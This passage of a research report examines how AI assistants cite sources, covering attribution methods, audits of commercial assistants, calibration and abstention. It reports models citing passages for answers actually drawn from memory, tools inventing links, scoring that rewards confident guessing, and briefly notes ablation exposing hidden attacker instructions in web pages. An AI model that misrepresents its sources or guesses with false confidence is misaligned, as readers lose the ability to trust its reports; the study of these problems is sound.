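For relevant but uncited documents, the attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The control does not change these rates, because removing the phrase restores the original input, in which the model did not cite the document. It does matter for documents the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered document somewhere in its answer in 58 of 69 such cases,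 an apparent rate of 84%. Without the phrase, it cited the document in all 69, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected documents the model already cited.

Part of the gap between 57% and 14% comes from the scoring. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those where the phrase did not reappear. Scoring the original experiment the same way would lower its 57% to roughly 36% to 40%, which is still above 14%, so the choice of model and prompt probably matters too.

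Rewarding correct final answers during training did not make search agents less likely to follow the pasted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. Two followed the phrase about as often as the original model, and one followed it slightly more often. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

### Changing the fact in the documents

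A more direct way to test whether an answer came from memory is to change the documents so that they contradict it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had models answer factual questions from five passages. They then took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, typically a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that gives the false value relied on the passages, while one that repeats the original relied on memory.

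The models took most values from the passages when the false date was 18 to 40 years off. Of the cases that could be classified, the smallest Qwen2.5 model answered from memory in 1.2%, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, in 13.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 15.7%. The rate also depends on how implausible the false date is. For the largest Qwen model, it was 8.5% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when it moved by 120 to 200.

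When the models answered from memory, they usually cited a passage anyway. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters did so in 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as when they took the answer from the passages. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model more usefully reported both the date in the passages and the date it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong.

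Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect which answers came from memory by using an entailment model, which checks whether a text supports a claim. It did no better than chance, even when it read only the cited passage (AUROC 0.53). They explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the answer passes a support check. This is a good reason to expect such checks to fail on unaltered documents, but it doesn't explain this result. For all 35 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave from memory, the value in the answer was missing from the cited passage because the experimenters had replaced it. A careful checker should have noticed the conflict, so the result is better evidence of the entailment model's weakness than of the problem they describe.

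### Removing a source and measuring the drop

Researchers can also test a source's influence by removing it, which they call ablation. They keep the model's original statement and calculate how probable the model finds it with and without the source:

drop for source i = log p(statement | all sources) − log p(statement | all sources but i)

The question stays in the input both times. A drop near zero means removing the source hardly matters. With natural logarithms, a drop of 0.69 means the statement is half as likely without the source.

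In an invented example, an assistant has three documents, A, B and C, and makes two statements, citing A for both. A and B each support both statements, and C is irrelevant.

| Documents the model receives | Probability of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | Probability of "The village school closed in 1974" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| B and C (A removed) | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| A and C (B removed) | 0.96 | 0.87 |
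| C only (A and B removed) | 0.94 | 0.05 |

Removing A causes a drop of log(0.96/0.95) = 0.01 for the statement about Canberra and log(0.90/0.88) = 0.02 for the one about the school. By this measure, the cited source had almost no influence on either. But removing both A and B causes a drop of 0.02 for Canberra and 2.89 for the school. The model could name the capital without either document, but it needed at least one of them for the statement about the school. Removing one source at a time can't distinguish these cases.

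*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) divides the documents into sentences and repeatedly removes a random half or so of them, recording the probability p of the original statement each time. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts log(p/(1 − p)) from which sentences were present, and uses each sentence's weight as its score. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

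With those 32 removals, the method takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and their results can be reused for every statement in the answer. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which users of commercial assistants normally can't see.

Redundant sources remain a problem, because a linear model adds up the effects of separate sentences and can't properly represent "either A or B is enough". Statements that follow from earlier ones are also difficult. If an answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no source, because the language model can work out the age from the first. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by making "he" refer to someone else.

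*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), a later method, approximates the effect of removing one source at a time. Measuring this normally takes one run per source, plus one with every source included. AttriBoT reuses calculations that the runs share. It can also test whole paragraphs first and examine sentences only in the most influential ones, or substitute a smaller model from the same family. Combining these methods can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. But AttriBoT is designed to reproduce the one-at-a-time scores, so it has the same difficulty with redundancy.

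Abbas and colleagues tested how well such scores separate answers from memory and answers from documents. Removing one passage at a time separated them only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without any documents raised the average AUROC to 0.79. This comparison was still not accurate enough to flag individual citations, since answers from memory are fairly rare. It also measures whether the model could answer from memory, and a model that could do so may still have used the document.

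Assistants that search in several steps need a different test, because a document can matter by suggesting the next search. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document an agent has read, replays the rest of its run, and checks whether the final answer got worse, the next search found less of the needed evidence, or the agent took more steps. Over 23,322 observations, this measure was almost uncorrelated (−0.026) with a static measure of each document's usefulness. A page that led the agent to a useful search may therefore deserve credit even if it contains nothing worth citing in the final answer.

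### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to add a citation. They asked simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether it became more likely to start a citation.

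The model's activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was one important influence on whether it cited the document. The question was identical in both runs, but copying that activity between runs could restore or prevent the citation. The model had apparently marked the name as one that also occurred in the document. Its activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that the model can determine whether to cite by matching names, in parallel with working out the answer. This isn't proven, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, and they mapped the process in one small model with one document at a time.

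Drawing on memory isn't necessarily a fault, because a model may recall a fact and use the document to confirm it. Dassen and colleagues examined citations in long reports by two Llama models. The parts of the network that researchers associate with stored knowledge were more active when the cited source supported the statement. Their labels recorded only whether the source supported the statement, so the study doesn't show which citations were post-rationalised.

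### When support is enough

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused the model to make it. Corroboration is enough for checking a date or finding a page to quote, however the model arrived at its answer, provided that the reader opens the page and needs only that claim.

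Finding sources for an answer the model already remembers is less adequate when the evidence is disputed, because a model looking for agreement may pass over the documents that disagree. A reader would then learn little about the balance of the research from three sound citations for a claim about a drug.

People who maintain an assistant also need to know which sources shaped its answers. If a hospital withdraws an outdated guideline from its assistant's documents, the advice will change only if the model was relying on that guideline. When an assistant misreads a passage, a search for supporting text may find nothing, but ablation can identify the passage it misread. Ablation can also expose instructions that attackers hide in web pages. In small tests of successful attacks, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source 85% to 99% of the time, depending on the attack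 and the model.

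## How often commercial assistants' citations hold up

Users and most outside researchers can ask ChatGPT or Gemini questions and check the pages it cites, but they can't remove a source and recalculate the model's probabilities. Their audits show whether the links work, whether the pages support the answers and what sort of sites an assistant relies on. The results range widely, partly because the products differ and partly because auditors count different things.

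### The first search assistants

In late February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four assistants that answered with links: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which did not yet give inline citations. The questions included past Google searches, essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam, debate topics and how-to queries. Two more sets came from a Reddit forum. One was posts from before July 2018, and the other was new posts that software sent to the assistants as soon as they appeared, so that the assistants could not copy answers from a thread a search engine had already indexed.

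Thirty-four people judged the results. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences that needed support, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the questions, while the other products answered almost all of them. Liu and colleagues saw no sign that skipping hard questions improved a product's scores.

One answer they show, about the James Webb Space Telescope, opens with an uncited sentence on the telescope's purpose. The next sentence credits Webb with the first direct image of an exoplanet and a picture of the Pillars of Creation, and cites NASA and CNN. The NASA page reports that Webb had confirmed an exoplanet, not photographed one, and the CNN page covers only the Pillars. The last sentence, about studying objects from outside the solar system, cites another NASA page that fully supports it. A reader who knew little about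 the telescope would have trouble telling which cited sentence was fully supported without opening the links.

### Medical answers and news articles

Wu and colleagues automated this kind of check for medical answers with a tool called SourceCheckup, described in *Nature Communications* in 2025. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of the answers from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. About 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support even when it had web search.

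The same product could produce both the figure for statements and the much worse-looking figures for answers. If an answer contains five statements, each with an independent 70% chance of being supported, the chance that all five are supported is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. About 83% of such answers would therefore contain at least one unsupported statement. In practice, errors probably cluster in some answers, which would make that share somewhat lower.

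News publishers want credit for their reporting as well as accuracy. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight search tools: ChatGPT Search, the free and paid versions of Perplexity, DeepSeek, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok. They chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

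The assistants had to trace each excerpt back to its page, which is the reverse of their usual task. The researchers chose only excerpts for which Google showed the original among its first three results, so an ordinary search could have found the pages. But ChatGPT Search got everything right in only 28% of cases and everything wrong in 57%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. Perplexity was wrong in 37%.

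Several tools invented links, and others linked to copies of the article on other sites. A copy can support a claim as well as the original, but linking to it sends readers to the wrong publisher. Even a licensing deal between the publisher and the AI company did not guarantee a correct citation. Some of the 20 publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so a tool may have had no legitimate way to read the article. It could then have declined to answer, but the tools were generally bad at declining.

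A study featured in Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* (2026) found the same lack of credit a year later. ChatGPT covered news outlets' distinctive content in 54% of its answers but almost never credited the newsroom that produced it. Claude, Gemini and Grok also did badly.

### News and elections in 2026

An assistant that cites more often isn't necessarily right more often. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (May 2026), a study of six models, reports that GPT-5 gave a link in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cited least often, in 84.7% of answers, but was right 93.7% of the time. Across all six models, the rank correlation between citing and being right was 0.31 (p = 0.54), though six models are too few to rule out a real relationship.

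Answers about news in Hindi had the lowest citation rate, at 86%, compared with about 94% for news from the US and Canada, and they were also less accurate. Poor search results may contribute to both problems, because the model has less to cite and less to base its answer on when a search finds little relevant material.

Forum AI, a company led by Meta's former head of news partnerships, Campbell Brown, tested four assistants on news questions using language-model judges that it had calibrated against experts. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of answers contained at least one factual error, such as a wrong date or a misattributed statement. ChatGPT had errors in about 9% of its answers, Gemini in 25%, Claude in 41% and Grok in 43%. ChatGPT was the most accurate here, but GPT-5 came fifth of six in the other study. The two studies used different questions and scoring, and may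 have tested different model versions, so it would be unwise to choose an assistant based on either ranking.

Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors, as The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported. This could mean that polished sourcing hides carelessness, or it could be a result of the scoring, because a long, detailed answer makes more claims that could be wrong.

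US states run their own elections, and each has an official election website that is usually the obvious best source for questions about voting. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from the autumn of 2025 and the winter of 2026 and found that the assistants directed voters to the official site less than half the time. Other sites may be accurate, but voting rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. An answer that faithfully cites an old page can give a voter outdated rules. Chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong by the midterms, as McQue (2026) reported in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

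### Real pages, poor sources

A cited source can support an assistant's claim and still be unreliable. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, October 2026) describes websites of unknown origin that posed as local news outlets and targeted key US House races. ChatGPT included these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

Suppose one of these sites publishes an article about how a candidate won funding for a local bridge but omits that her opponent sponsored the bill. An assistant repeats the story and links to it. The page supports every word of the answer, so citation recall and precision are both perfect. But the reader also needs to know that the "newspaper" is a campaign effort, or at least that nobody knows who runs it.

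Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, assistants drew on unreliable outlets and sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites made to resemble them. In other cases, there may be no better source to find. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes how propagandists target "data voids", subjects on which authoritative information is scarce. A propaganda site may be the only page that answers a question about an obscure county contest, whereas one about a presidential race competes with thousands of other pages in the search results.

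Search engines have some of the same weaknesses. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard to put 30 questions based on false narratives to AI assistants and search engines. For the most part, the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them, which suggests that part of the assistants' problem comes from search. The assistants failed less often overall, but the standards differed. NPR counted an assistant as failing if, for example, it repeated a false narrative or left a false premise unchallenged, and a search engine as failing only if the relevant links on its first page contained nothing but false information.

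Forum AI found that 35% of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets, according to The Star. The percentage doesn't distinguish between quoting an outlet to show what a government says, which is good practice, and relying on it alone to establish what happened, which is not.

Companies also have a stake in how their products are described. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected 396,188 citations from three assistants over 90 days and found that 64.3% of ChatGPT's citations were to brands' own websites, compared with 16.8% of Gemini's. Reddit alone received 13% of Gemini's citations. A manufacturer's website is a good source for a product's dimensions but a poor one for judging its quality. GopherCite's answer about Red Bull had the same weakness.

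Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT is shifting towards better sources. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that, in data collected by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, government health, research and regulators' sites rose in ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explainer sites fell. This is encouraging, especially for health questions, but the rankings don't measure whether ChatGPT represented those sites correctly.

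### What the percentages count

The James Webb answer's score depends on what is counted. All three links led to real pages, so a check of links would give it 100%. Only one of its three citations supports the sentence it follows, so its citation precision is 33%. Only one of its three sentences has full support, so its citation recall is also 33%. An auditor who counted whole answers would give it 0%, because part of it lacks support.

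The published audits vary in the same way.

| Audit | Questions | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mixed, from Google searches to essay topics | Sentences that citations fully support | 51.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same | Citations that support their sentence | 74.5% |
| SourceCheckup | Medical | Answers that sources do not fully support | 50–90% |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Excerpts from news articles | Excerpts that ChatGPT Search traced correctly in every detail | 28% |
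| Forum AI | News and politics | Answers with at least one factual error | About 30% |
| States United Democracy Center | Voting | Answers that point to the official state site | Under 50% |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully ranked against each other. A product could do well on support and badly on official sources, or the reverse. Forum AI's error rate does not measure citations.

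The difficulty of the questions matters just as much. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that some of its prompts deliberately lead the assistant towards a false claim and others imitate someone trying to produce propaganda. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate does not measure how often an ordinary user should expect a false answer. NewsGuard also warns that an audit repeated weeks later will probably give different results because new reporting appears, and that a user's location, language and subscription can change the answer.

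The number of citations per answer can vary widely between studies. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to four assistants to look for AI-generated pages among their sources. ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer and Perplexity 7.9. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer, and Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. The subject of the questions and the way researchers collected the answers probably account for much of the difference.

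The assistants also cited largely different pages. The four products in *Synthetic Sources?* cited 26,266 different sources in total. Adding up each product's own count gives only 998 more than that, so at most 998 sources, or about 4%, appeared in more than one product's answers. A finding about ChatGPT's sources is therefore weak evidence about Copilot's, even on the same questions.

Southern reports that most of ChatGPT's answers to logged-out free users involved no search. An audit that switches search on, or counts only answers with links, therefore leaves out a large share of what those users see.

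### Whether citations have improved

These studies differ too much in method and subject matter to show whether citations have become more or less reliable. SourceCheckup found support for about 70% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search, compared with 51.5% of sentences in the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues. But SourceCheckup used software to judge medical answers, while Liu and colleagues used people to judge answers on many subjects. In OpenBioRQ, the 2026 test on open biomedical questions, sources fully supported only 37.4% of citations, compared with 74.5% in the 2023 study. Its questions are ones researchers have not yet settled, where a source is likely to back only part of a claim. Liu and colleagues also gave credit to some partly supporting citations, which the 37.4% leaves out.

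A better test would be to ask successive versions of a product the same questions and score the answers by the same rules. States United came closer to this than most by collecting answers in two seasons. It noted improvements, but fewer than half of the answers pointed to official sites.

NewsGuard has compared results from year to year, but for false claims rather than citations. In August 2025, the assistants it audited answered every prompt and were wrong 35% of the time, whereas a year earlier they had sometimes declined to answer. An assistant that stops declining can give both more right answers and more wrong ones, so the change is hard to call simply better or worse.

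The evidence therefore doesn't show whether citation support has improved since 2023, or by how much. The newest models named in these audits are from the GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 generations, and the results may not apply to the flagship models released since.

### ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface

Many researchers use software to send questions directly to a model through its application programming interface (API), so that they can choose the exact model and collect thousands of answers automatically. But people who use ChatGPT get the model together with OpenAI's instructions and search setup, and these affect which pages it cites.

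In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (October 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues put 80 real user questions, half in English and half in Chinese, to ChatGPT and to a matching model through OpenAI's API, asking each system every question 20 times. They collected both sets of answers within the same three days. They also read the data that ChatGPT's server sends to the browser, which shows the searches ChatGPT ran and the pages it found.

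| Overlap between citations | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cited pages that the API also cited | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| ChatGPT's cited sites that the API also cited | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| The API's cited pages that ChatGPT also cited | 16.4% | 23.3% |
| The API's cited sites that ChatGPT also cited | 27.7% | 40.5% |

An audit through the API would thus have missed about seven in eight of the pages ChatGPT cited, and three quarters of the sites. Jiang and colleagues then added every page the API had found but not cited, along with five pages of Google results. The combined set still contained only 28.3% of the pages ChatGPT cited with GPT-5.3 and 26.2% with GPT-5.5.

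Part of the difference may come from the search. ChatGPT rewrites questions before searching, and in about two thirds of the runs on Chinese questions it searched only in English. Jiang and colleagues also counted supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a reference but may not display separately, so the overlap could be somewhat different for the links users see.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, found even less overlap. They asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 multiple-choice questions on social bias and safety, three times in ChatGPT and three times through the API. Both versions cited only 4% of the pages, and 7% of the sites, that either cited for a question. On a question about verbal abuse, ChatGPT cited HelpGuide and *Psychology Today*, while the API cited Netsweeper, although both chose the same answer.

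People don't typically ask these questions, and three runs capture less of a model's usual range of sources than 20 runs do. Encarnación and colleagues also did not report how much the citations varied between runs of the same version, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary variation. They did report this for the answers, which differed more often between ChatGPT and the API than between runs of either one.

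Accuracy also depended on the version tested. On the safety questions, turning on web search lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 80.6% in the API, but only from 85.9% to 84.4% in ChatGPT. A researcher who tested only the API would have greatly overestimated how much search harmed ChatGPT's answers.

The size of the gap depends on the company and the model. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared products with API models on questions about mental health. In English, ChatGPT cited 641 different sites, while GPT-5.4 mini cited 21 through the API, where it searched in only about half of its requests. ChatGPT may have been running a different model, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Google's AI Overview cited 468 sites and Gemini 3.5 Flash cited 457, while Perplexity cited 221 and its API model, Sonar, cited 174. Google's and Perplexity's API models therefore did not rely on a much narrower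 range of sources than their products, though the sites themselves may have differed.

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Encarnación and colleagues checked whether the cited pages supported the answers. API audits may therefore give a fair idea of how well a model represents the pages it reads, but they are a poor guide to which pages ChatGPT's users see. Finding that out requires questioning ChatGPT itself, repeatedly, because the pages it finds vary between runs. Across 20 runs of the same question, 41% of the pages it found with GPT-5.3 and 45% with GPT-5.5 appeared in only one run. Repeated answers may not all come from the same model, however. In two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions, ChatGPT silently switched to a fallback model, after 14 answers in one and 16 in the other.

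## Citations, confidence and willingness to say "I don't know"

An assistant can state low confidence in a doubtful answer, or it can decline to answer. Either helps only if the assistant does it mainly when its answer would be wrong. Retrieved documents often make a model more confident and less likely to decline, even when they don't contain the answer.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be correct. Researchers usually ask the model to state a number with each answer, sort the answers into bins by that number, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

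ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here N is the total number of answers, |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average stated confidence. The sum runs over all bins. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
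|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.075 + 0.045 + 0 = 0.12, so the assistant's stated confidence is off by 12 percentage points on average.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. This assistant got 69 answers right, so it could have had an ECE of 0 by stating 69% every time, but readers couldn't have used that figure to tell which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore often report AUROC as well, which here is the probability that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25.

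### How search affects stated confidence

*Look It Up* (2025) asked four commercial models to rate their confidence from 0 to 1, with and without web search.

| Model | ECE without search | ECE with search | Brier score without search | Brier score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
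| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Search made the answers more accurate overall, but it also raised the models' confidence and worsened their calibration. With search, all four had worse Brier scores than if they had stated 50% confidence every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 0.41 is hard to reconcile with an ECE of only 0.21, unless a minority of its confidence figures were very far off. Users would still have been better off with search, but they would have had less reason to rely on the stated confidence.

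*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests a reason. When a model runs code, a mistake often produces an error message, but a web search almost always returns something, whether or not it is relevant or accurate, and the results tend to share words with the question. The model therefore gets little warning that its answer may be wrong, and the act of searching itself seems to raise its confidence.

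An experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, supports part of this explanation. They gave two small open models questions with one passage that contained the answer, then added two unhelpful passages. The models' average confidence rose when the extra passages were unrelated to the question or merely on the same topic. Calibration deteriorated most when the extra passages supported a wrong answer, because confidence stayed about the same despite the conflicting evidence.

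Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested four models, including these two, with ordinary search results from Wikipedia. The average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, which is very high. They marked an answer correct only if it contained the reference answer almost word for word, so some correct answers probably counted as wrong and made the models look more overconfident than they were. There are also no matching results without retrieval, so we can't tell whether the documents caused the poor calibration.

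Training models on about 2,000 examples to judge whether each passage was useful before answering improved their expected calibration error by 10.9% on the kind of questions used in training and by 8.0% on others. One training rule is that a model should fall back on what it learned in pretraining when any of the passages supports a wrong answer. That is sensible for settled facts, but it could cause errors when the documents disagree because one of them is newer than the model.

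Search doesn't always harm calibration. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of models that forecast events, cites work by Lacombe and colleagues that found better calibration with search on general questions. In its own tests, search consistently improved forecasts about economics and sport, but often made no difference to forecasts about politics or about science and technology, or made them worse. It attributes this to public web pages containing more of the relevant information for some subjects than for others.

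### When the documents don't contain the answer

A model given documents should ideally answer when it has enough information and decline when it doesn't. To study this, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (*Sufficient Context*, 2024) defined context as sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer using only the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The information doesn't have to be true, so a document with a wrong answer can be sufficient, and software can apply the test without knowing the right answer.

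Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Joren and colleagues then had it label whether the context was sufficient for each question in three sets. In one set, where questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context.

All three large models tested declined to answer less often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. A drop is desirable if the documents supply the answers. Gemini's 100% rate seems to reflect the prompt more than a judgment about each question, so its drop probably exaggerates the effect of the documents.

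More worryingly, when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer where they could have declined. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any documents may make a model more confident. These models are now old, but *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. Search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but made the models 12.8% worse at declining unanswerable ones. They did worst on questions that left out necessary information, such as a question about when "the bridge" opened that didn't specify which bridge. On these questions, the models kept searching for evidence that could not settle the answer.

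Declining whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict. The models in Joren and colleagues' study answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, mostly using information learned in training. In other cases, a document supplied a missing piece of information, or the model guessed correctly on a yes/no question. Joren and colleagues got better results by using both the model's stated confidence and the label for sufficient context to decide when to answer. Among the questions answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. Training smaller models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer worked less well. The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

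### The missing test of the instruction to cite

These studies compare answers with and without documents, or with better and worse documents. None of them keeps the documents the same and changes only the instruction to cite, so they can't show how that instruction affects confidence or how often assistants decline to answer.

Requiring citations could either increase or decrease a model's willingness to say "I don't know." A model that has to cite a passage for every statement may decline more often when no passage fits. It may also cite a passage that shares only a few words with the question, then state high confidence because it has found something to cite. Yeginbergen and colleagues' tests of constrained output produced many refusals, but these followed formatting failures and so provide little evidence of how uncertain the model was.

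A direct test could repeat Zhang and colleagues' comparison and also record the model's stated confidence and how often it declines to answer. Some questions should come with documents that don't contain the answer, since that is where an instruction to cite could help or harm the most.

### Why guessing scores better than declining

Scoring is another cause of overconfidence, and it is unrelated to documents. Kalai and colleagues criticise scoring that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Under this scoring, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better however small p is.

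Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. The first declines to answer those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. A developer who chooses by score will choose the second.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

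p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A model therefore does best by answering when its chance of being right is above the threshold and declining when it is below. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.)

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
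|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

The question has to state the threshold because the best strategy depends on it. Without it, a model that often declines and one that rarely does could each score higher, depending on the penalty for wrong answers, and developers would struggle to agree on a fair penalty. Using a range of thresholds would also let testers measure whether a model declines at the right times without asking it to state its confidence as a number.

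Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine marked answers either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" might still score lower than a passable answer with some false statements in it. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the best-known benchmarks keep penalising uncertainty.

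The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only which strategy scores best, not how much of the models' overconfidence comes from developers pursuing these scores. A chart from OpenAI fits that explanation. It shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Other parts of that training could also have caused the change.

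Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when it finds nothing decisive, a guess still has a higher expected score than declining. An instruction to cite doesn't remove it either, unless the grader deducts points for unsupported claims. Telling a model that it may decline helped with invented references in Naboulsi's experiment, but it doesn't always work. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

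### When the prompt already contains a citation

A user may also paste a claim and a source for it into the prompt. Khurana and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorityBench, to measure how such citations affect a model's response. They took 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, some true and some false, and paired each with a real citation and an invented one, for a total of 220,564 prompts. They also presented each claim without a citation for comparison.

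A typical prompt might cite "Moreau et al., 2011" (an invented example) for the claim that plants absorb carbon dioxide. The model gets only the source's author, year, and journal or other venue, not its text. A second model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct answer and judged whether each response contained a hallucination.

The table gives the share of responses that it judged to contain one. Khurana and colleagues tested most of the models on a representative sample of about 15,000 prompts, and all the results in the table are for samples of that size.

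| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, invented citation | False claim, no citation | Effect of an invented citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% | More errors |
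| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% | No clear change |

An invented citation beside a true claim raised the error rate in all seven models, by 3.2 to 22.3 percentage points. (For three models, the reported increase is up to a point smaller than the difference in the table, apparently because the baselines differ slightly.) On false claims, the error rate fell by 6.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13.9 for Llama, and rose in three other models by at most 4.6 points.

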